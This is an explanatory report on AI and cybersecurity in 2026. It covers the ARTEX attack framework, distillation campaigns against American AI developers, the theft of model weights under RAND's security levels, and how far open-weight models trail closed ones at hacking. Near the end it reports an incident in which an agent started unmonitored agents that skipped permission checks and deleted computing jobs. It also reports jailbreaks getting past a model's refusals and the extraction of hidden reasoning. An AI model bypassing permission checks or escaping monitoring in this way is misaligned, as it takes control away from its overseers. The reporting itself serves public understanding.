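On 24 November, the New York Times reported that hackers had breached a system that the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies use to analyse publicly available and commercial information. Officials believed that the hackers had used ARTEX, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), and an unnamed source told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved. The system could still hold information useful to a spy, such as search histories that reveal what the analysts are following, though nobody has confirmed that the hackers saw any. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) noted that a Times reporter wrote that early clues pointed to China but that the investigation was "in very early stages".

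By 4 December, the newspaper's sources were more confident and thought hackers linked to China had most likely carried out this intrusion and two others, at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. IANS reported that it was still unclear how serious the breaches were and that none of the agencies had publicly named a culprit. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes and cracks down on hacking, and objected to the use of cybersecurity issues "to smear China", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

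Official documents support only part of the story. In an alert on 30 November, CISA said it had responded to many incidents involving tools such as ARTEX, some of them at federal civilian agencies, but it didn't name the victims or a country. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI's November alert doesn't connect ARTEX to these three breaches, and that Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 don't show that the group was behind them. The public case against China therefore rests on officials whom the Times didn't name, and who may have good evidence they can't share.

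ARTEX is a poor clue to who was responsible. Its developer is Chinese, but anybody could download it, and its known users include North Korean groups and criminals. This may be one reason why well-funded state hackers use a free tool. Software they wrote themselves could leave a recognisable trace, which would help investigators identify them more than a tool that hundreds of others use.

### Known methods and a lot of noise

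ARTEX tries well-known attack techniques quickly and in large numbers, including guessing weak passwords, exploiting flaws in websites and reading keys left in configuration files, Infobae reported. It doesn't introduce new techniques, according to Microsoft. The FBI found that it is especially good at finding systems that get little attention, such as old services and supplier portals. An organisation can remove many of these openings by installing patches and keeping track of which machines face the internet. That is a lot of work for a large company with thousands of forgotten servers, and the agents can search around the clock for any openings it misses.

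The agents are also easy to notice. By default, ARTEX does not hide its activity. It sends bursts of varied requests and retries failed attempts faster than any person could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that such frameworks "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future ones may be built for stealth, Help Net Security reported. On real networks, unlike in AISI's simulated ones, this noise helps a defender who is watching, provided that a person or an automated system can respond within minutes.

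The noise also affects what the public knows about attackers, because researchers find the loud campaigns and the exposed consoles first. If a state were quietly using a stronger model against a few targets, these reports would probably not show it, so they can't establish that attackers use only cheap models.

### What different attackers need

A rough calculation shows why a cheap model suits many criminals. If an attempted intrusion uses 10 million output tokens, it costs about $9 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $300 with GPT-5.5. If V4-Pro succeeds in 2% of attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeds in 6%, and a victim is worth $2,000 to the attacker, each attempt with V4-Pro brings in $40 on average, for a profit of $31. Using GPT-5.5 raises the average return to $120, but the attacker loses $180 per attempt after paying for the tokens.

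In general, the stronger model is the better buy when

(extra chance of success) × (value of a victim) > extra cost.

With these invented success rates, the more expensive model pays off only when a victim is worth more than about $7,300. A criminal who works through thousands of small, neglected systems makes less than that from each and can do well with an adequate model. The price of the model hardly matters to an extortion gang that hopes for millions from one large company, or to someone with a stolen key. The main obstacles for these attackers are the model's refusals and the risk of being noticed by the provider, so safeguards on hosted models still matter even when cheaper models are widely available.

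Spies often can't switch to an easier victim, because they want the files of a particular ministry. A clumsy attempt to get in may alert the defenders and spoil the next one. Spies therefore gain most from a model that can find zero-days and avoid detection, and none of the public accounts of ARTEX describe such a model. They can still use a cheap model for routine work, such as searching hundreds of suppliers to find one with a way in.

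North Korean hackers both spy for the state and steal money for it. They and the less well-equipped state groups may benefit a lot from ARTEX, because it saves them from building a framework themselves. The best-equipped services already have skilled people and their own tools, so a cheap model mostly lets them do more routine work, while one of the strongest models could get them into networks that their own specialists haven't managed to enter.

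## Copying a model by collecting its answers

The cheap Chinese models that most ARTEX users rely on may owe part of their skill to American ones. American AI companies and the US government accuse DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors of improving their models through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. A company can copy a model this way without stealing its weights, by using accounts to ask it a very large number of questions.

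### How distillation works

The copier writes questions in the field it cares about, such as programming, and sends them to the stronger model (the teacher). It records the answers and throws out the bad ones, for instance programs that don't work when run. It then trains its own model (the student) to give the remaining answers to the same questions.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For a question x with a recorded answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

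loss = −Σ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is high when the student finds the teacher's tokens unlikely. A token to which the student gives a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gives 50% adds 0.7. As the loss falls, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including in answer to similar questions that weren't in the set.

The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which reveals little about how to solve it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic considers transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for a copier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide the full transcripts from users, and copiers look for ways to make the models reveal them.

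A student model can also learn through reinforcement learning instead of imitating the teacher model's answers. The student attempts many tasks, and its developer's software rewards the successful attempts. A developer copying a model can have the teacher write the tasks or grade the attempts. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

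### What carries over

Early attempts at copying were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT's answers. The student models picked up its confident style so well that human raters often found them about as good as ChatGPT, but the models barely improved on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover.

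Students learn more from reasoning transcripts. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, describes training a smaller model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The student solved 73% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead gave it extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) raised another student's score on the same competition from 27% to 50% using only 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. The competition had just 30 problems, so this was a gain of seven correct answers.

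Both students had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the transcripts probably taught them mainly to apply it patiently. A thousand examples can't replace that earlier training. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

No public study seems to have measured how much hacking skill a student gains from distillation. A good test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on the teacher's transcripts, and compare them on exercises like AISI's. The available evidence comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many other ways.

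Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. In a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 0%.

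Moonshot and DeepSeek face the same accusation as Zhipu, so distillation evidently doesn't guarantee much hacking skill. Zhipu may have collected more security data than they did, or done more training of its own. Zhipu would have struggled to collect advanced attacks directly, because the public American models refuse most requests for them and only vetted users can use Mythos. But a copier can easily collect ordinary programming work, and hacking takes much the same skill.

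Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But in Anthropic's tests, the released version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. Simple tricks got past the refusals in 64% to 92% of attempts. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove the refusals, the model refused only 6% of requests. Open-weight models have this weakness whether or not their developers used distillation.

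### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

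Anthropic said it had identified the companies through network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It said some of this information matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic published only a description of the evidence, so outsiders can't check it, and its post includes no reply from the accused companies. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, says the boundary between legitimate use and abuse is "often blurry". Austin Horng-En Wang of the RAND research institute suggested that Anthropic might be building a case against selling more chips to China. Anthropic did argue for export controls on chips in the same post.

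The White House made a similar accusation against China in an April memo, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic later accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop.

On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also claimed distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' model development. To support their attribution, the agencies listed the American models and skills that the companies had allegedly copied, but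 did not include the account records behind the lists.

The agencies' list for DeepSeek can't be right as it stands. They wrote that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for about a month at most when Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time, but it could probably have used the data only in the last stages of training. In July, Moonshot denied having created Kimi K3 through distillation.

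On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. It had seen 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, only about four per user, and had stopped a related group of more than 15,000 users by 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the company's encryption or got into its databases. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one operation.

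OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to say more "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). It also did not say which models the users had targeted, how often they had succeeded or how many of them had links to Moonshot (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Independent researchers had found a similar weakness in systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies then fixed it. Their work supports OpenAI's account of how the extraction was possible, but not its claim about who was behind it.

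The evidence for the most recent accusation is the thinnest. In October, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* adds that DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. Nobody has published logs, account records or training data that would confirm the story. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar wording in two models' answers wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

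### Anthropic's new defences

On 12 October, Anthropic said that new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extract from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Anthropic now restricts how users can move hidden reasoning between conversations and accounts. It has trained filters to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. It also links suspicious accounts so that it can ban whole networks, sometimes within two hours of a campaign starting. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive.

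These measures also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic says the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could still have up to 100 blocked, and might have to pay for some of them. Several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic also gave up revenue from trillions of tokens, because copiers pay for access.

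The three agencies recommend another defence, subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of distillation. When the suspicion is wrong, this could do more damage than refusing to answer, because a customer notices a refusal but may not notice slightly worse code.

The 90% to 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which no outsider has audited. Presumably it covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect, so the measured amount would also fall if copiers learned to look like ordinary customers. The remaining data could still be useful. If a copier used to collect 10 million transcripts, a 99% cut would leave 100,000, a hundred times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used. But teaching a model a broad set of skills takes far more data than preparing it for one mathematics competition, so the cut would probably hinder copiers.

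Copiers can also switch to another developer's models, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* observes. Unnamed sources claimed in October that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If the companies did move, they may instead have been drawn by Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, since MiniMax's switch in February suggests that copiers follow the newest models. OpenAI had also faced a copying campaign in July, before Anthropic introduced most of the new defences.

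### Why one developer's protection depends on another's

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airlines as an example. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags but has to trust other airlines to screen the bags they transfer to it. Suppose that screening costs c, and that a bomb causes a loss of L. Without screening, one of the airline's own bags destroys the plane with probability p. If the other airline doesn't screen, one of its bags does so with probability q. The first airline should then screen when

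c < pL if the other airline screens, and

c < p(1 − q)L if it doesn't.

The second limit is lower because screening its own bags does an airline no good if a bag from the other airline destroys the plane anyway. An airline therefore has less reason to screen carefully when the other doesn't.

Distillation has a similar structure, because a copier needs only one good teacher. Suppose that developers A and B have equally good models. If a Chinese competitor copies either, it takes customers from both, and each loses 10. Protection costs a developer 3. If both protect their models, the chance of a successful copy falls to 20%. If only one does, the copier uses the other's model and certainly succeeds. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

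| | B protects | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | −5, −5 | −13, −10 |
| A doesn't | −10, −13 | −10, −10 |

There are two equilibria. A does better by protecting its model if it expects B to do the same, but otherwise wastes 3 by protecting it. A should protect its model only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 37.5%.

Now suppose that a developer with good defences shares what it learns about fraudulent accounts and their methods. The other developer can then block some of the copying even without defences of its own, so the chance of a copy falls from 100% to 60% when only one of them pays for protection. The one that pays gets −9 (3 for the defences plus an expected loss of 6), which is better than the −10 it would get if neither paid. If one developer is already paying, the other gets −5 by paying too, instead of −6 by not paying. Each therefore does best by protecting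 its model, whatever the other does.

Sharing can also remove a developer's reason to pay for its own defences. If one developer's warnings alone cut the chance of a copy to 40%, the other gets −4 by relying on them and −5 by paying for its own defences. Income from copiers adds to this temptation. If the chance of a copy is 60%, an unprotected developer that earns 2 from copiers also gets −4. OpenAI has already given its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic has been passing technical information to other AI developers and cloud providers since at least February.

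American developers also cannot protect skills that have already leaked. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that once one Chinese developer has extracted a skill, others can distil it freely from that developer's model (CNAS, 2026).

### How much of China's progress it explains

Chinese models are better than their developers' computing power would suggest. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that also covers AI risks. Researchers estimate that this difference alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but the observed lag is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like having four times as many chips.

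These figures are consistent if the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio in computing power. Since 16 is 4 × 4, a fourfold gain would halve the lag from 13 months to six and a half. But distillation would then explain the whole difference, although other causes may also contribute. DeepSeek has found ways to get more out of its chips. Over half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work.

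The estimate also depends heavily on the ratio of computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. On the same logarithmic rule, the expected lag would be

13 × ln 5.3 / ln 16 ≈ 8 months,

so that distillation, talent and better methods together would have to explain only a month or two. The two ratios come from different dates and may count different things. Chinese companies also rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia, which makes their computing power hard to measure. Either way, distillation's share could be anything from most of the unexplained progress to a small part of it.

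The volume of copied data doesn't settle the question either. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. Such a small amount can't be the source of most of a model's knowledge, though it could noticeably improve the model's reasoning in a chosen field. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges the impact of the February campaigns as very mixed. He accepts that distillation can help a company catch up much faster, but notes that nobody knows how much copying went undetected.

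The agencies' phrase "critical core" is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports. It describes the last stages of training better than the whole process, because a company needs a strong model of its own before transcripts from another model are of much use.

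## Theft of model weights and unauthorised access

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the model itself, including any abilities the developer has withheld from the public, whereas distillation produces only an imitation, limited to the fields the copier asked about. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners, but the weights were still on computers that someone could break into.

### What a thief gets and still needs

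Someone with a stolen API key can use the model only through the provider, and loses access once the owner cancels the key. A thief with the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model in private for as long as it is useful. Privacy matters most to spies, because a request for help breaking into a particular ministry reveals the target to the provider.

RAND (2024), the research institute whose report on protecting weights set out the security levels now in common use, names only two things a thief needs to misuse a stolen model: computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, an attempted intrusion using 100 million tokens, AISI's limit in its tests of Mythos Preview, would cost less than $500.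 A thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Those prices are old and exclude the work of getting the model to run. Even Kimi K3 needs dozens of specialised chips, and a leading closed model may need more. The thief also needs engineers who can run an unfamiliar model without its developer's software, and more skilled ones to train it further. An intelligence service or a large AI company has such people. A small criminal gang would probably get more out of a stolen key, unless a better-equipped thief published the weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

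### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to obtain a model's weights without permission, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They then defined five levels of security, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

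| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everybody | Software updates, two-step logins, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access only through software that hinders copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
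| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A simple calculation shows why the number of layers rises so steeply. If a criminal gang has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, it has a 1% chance of getting through two. An intelligence agency with a stock of zero-days might get through each layer half the time, which would give it a 25% chance against two layers, 6% against four and 0.4% against eight. But layers help only on the routes they cover. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A thief who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server could avoid all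 eight layers.

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large and answers are small. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and

time to copy = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave.

A system that writes 100,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 0.4 megabytes of text a second. If the hardware capped outgoing data at that rate, copying two terabytes of model weights would take about 58 days, compared with under five hours over a one-gigabit connection. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects. Others thought they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

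The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two. Some believed that the level 3 measures would keep everybody out, others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". The May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, calls for standards that reduce developers' productivity as little as possible.

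### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said neither was fully at level 3 (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

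If that is right, the companies can stop most criminals but probably not a determined intelligence service. The rating is a judgement, though. RAND offers its levels as guidance and says they aren't a complete standard or a compliance regime, so companies aren't certified against them. In an undated talk, *Security*, a speaker similarly estimated that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps at the start of level 4, but acknowledged that no company states its level publicly.

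Anthropic told the newspaper that it had worked especially hard to protect its models and had invested more in recent months, according to newmoney's *Financial Times*. It called protection against state hackers a matter of national security that requires industry and government to cooperate. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced models. Outsiders cannot judge from either answer whether the defences would hold against a foreign intelligence service.

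The assessments concern how well the companies could resist a theft, not whether one has happened. The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring because, as RAND points out, the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years.

Anthropic's own risk report, published in August, is better evidence than the anonymous rating, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, though it is better placed to judge its own defences than its competitors'.

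The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them. The redactions may keep useful information from attackers, but they also stop outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and the models that attackers can use improve faster than defences do. Stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it harder to get at a model's abilities through an account.

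### Suppliers, employees and agents

In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a breach at its data-labelling suppliers, whose workers rate and correct models' answers. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that the contractors took no weights and reached no customer data. The Week's *AI arms race* probably describes the same incident when it reports that Anthropic was investigating "unauthorised access" through a supplier.

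The contractors had stolen access, so Anthropic could end the breach by closing the route they used, whereas it couldn't have recalled a stolen copy of the weights. The weak point was also outside the group of partners that Anthropic had carefully chosen for Project Glasswing. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did feedback work for Anthropic's suppliers between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the suppliers had vetted them. Most of them probably never had a way to reach Mythos Preview, but a few dishonest workers and one flaw are enough to cause a breach.

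In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had uploaded them to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the infrastructure for training and running models and didn't include a leading model's weights. But the case shows how long a trusted employee can copy files before anybody notices.

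Know-how is even harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that researchers can pass on a useful training method in a short conversation, or somebody can read it off a screen. A rival that got both the weights and the methods could use the stolen model now and build a better one later.

AI agents inside a company create a further risk because they work with an employee's permissions. The August risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other, unmonitored agents that skipped permission checks. The company found out when one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Nothing suggests an attempted theft, but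 a thief who took over an employee's account would want unmonitored agents like these. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

### Why rivals underinvest in security

Many of these weaknesses exist because researchers want quick and easy access to models so they can test them, retrain them and compare versions. Every approval or locked room slows them down. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be safe unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it would ease the conflict, but it still has to be built.

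OpenAI has accepted some of these drawbacks. While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. After DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, OpenAI tightened security faster, according to Babel's *FT*. It moved much of its technology to offline computers and required specific approval for any outside connection. These rules protect secrets, but they also keep researchers from learning that a colleague has already solved the same problem.

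A developer that weighs only its own interests pays for more security when

(t₀ − t₁)L > C,

where t₀ and t₁ are the chances of theft before and after the improvement, L is the developer's own loss from a theft, and C is the cost of the improvement, including the delay. Suppose that better security cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 10% and costs 4. If a theft would cost the developer 10, the improvement is worth only 2 to it, so it doesn't pay. If hospitals, banks and other outsiders would lose another 40, the improvement is worth 10 to everyone together, and society would want the developer to make it.

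Competition widens this gap in two ways. It raises C, because a rival can win customers during the delay. It can also reduce the benefit of security, since a spy who can't steal one company's hacking model may steal an equally good one from a competitor. Customers can't easily reward the more careful company, because they see a model's speed and price but not who can copy its weights.

Anne Neuberger, a former White House deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "frankly be required" to do much more. A rule that applied to all American developers would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, since American rivals would face similar delays, but it wouldn't slow down Chinese developers. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies, which would lower C instead. RAND also expected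 companies to need such help to reach level 5.

### A theft that halves the lead

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is

s = min(1, lead/e),

where e is enmity. Take the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a safety of 0.25. If the second team steals enough to halve the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety also halves, to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 87.5%.

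A larger lead gives some protection. At an enmity of 0.4, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can be completely safe, because 0.6/0.4 is above the cap of 1. Halving its lead lowers its safety by only a quarter, to 0.75. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can lose half its lead and remain completely safe.

The formula assumes that the leader knows about the theft. In the first example, a leader that didn't know would keep its safety at 0.25. The second team, now only 0.1 behind, could then win the race with a safety of just under 0.15. In that case, the chance of disaster would be about 85%, slightly lower than after a known theft.

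A theft threatens the leader's position in the race only if the thief is a serious competitor. A criminal gang could use stolen weights to attack hospitals, but it wouldn't threaten the developer's lead. A rival AI company would gain a strong model at once, but it might struggle to build the next one without the methods and computers used to make the first. The victim could then regain its lead with its next model, unless the thief still had access to its systems.

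### Theft as a reason to build more slowly

The risk of theft can also be an argument against rushing. A developer that can't protect its weights could lose its strongest model to a foreign intelligence service. In that case, waiting until security improves protects the developer's lead as well as the public.

In the inequality above, the developer's loss from theft, L, should grow as its models become more capable. With the same chances of theft and a cost of 4, better security is worth the delay once L exceeds 20. A government that counted everyone's losses would want the developer to wait at a lower level of capability.

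The delay may also shorten the lead by less than its own length. Suppose a rival gets a share g of its progress by stealing from the leader. When the leader gives up a month of progress, the rival loses g months, so the lead shrinks by only 1 − g months. A two-month delay therefore shortens the lead by one month if g is a half, and by the full two months if the rival makes all its progress independently. No public evidence shows that Chinese developers have stolen weights from the leading American companies, so g may be close to zero for theft alone. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger against spies and criminals who can't build such models themselves than against rival developers who can.

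Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 included a version of this idea. As Anthropic recalled when it introduced a rewritten version, the policy called for stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model passed certain levels of capability. Under such a rule, poor security can delay a stronger model, so even a developer in a hurry has a reason to improve security. How much the rule slows a developer depends on which thieves the safeguards have to stop. In August 2026, Anthropic's protections still did not cover theft by the most capable states, though it was already selling Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.

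## How long a lead lasts and what defenders can do with it

Even if nobody steals a restricted model, its head start ends once another developer publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking. Testers measure this lag by finding an older closed model that a new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. For hacking in 2026, most estimates of the lag are between four and seven months. In that time a browser maker can fix hundreds of flaws, but a hospital may not have installed even the patches released at the start.

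### How far behind the followers are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking exercises, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. On the 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a model seven months older, so its lag on that test exceeded AISI's range.

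These hacking figures are easy to confuse with figures for AI in general. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, but that was across five fields, including mathematics and the natural sciences. 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months for Chinese models, also in general ability. When CAISI looked at hacking alone, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's four months. Lyptus Research found that open models trailed by 5.7 months in hacking, according to The Decoder.

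The most recent estimate is longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scored at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, in January or February. AISI had placed GLM-5.2 at about the same level, yet GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking. One likely explanation is the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. A model that has covered most of that jump, but not all of it, still matches only the models that came before Mythos Preview. The tests also differ, since Epoch AI combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. The two estimates therefore don't show that the lag is growing again.

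Even a single test can give two different estimates of how long a lead lasts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But in the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, hardly further than the 16 steps of Opus 4.6 from five months before. The best American models averaged 28.5. The first completion matters most to a defender worried about a single lucky attack, while the average better indicates how often attacks will succeed.

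GLM-5.3 came closer to the leaders. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's advantage if Z.ai used the public versions of its rivals' models, which often refuse such work.

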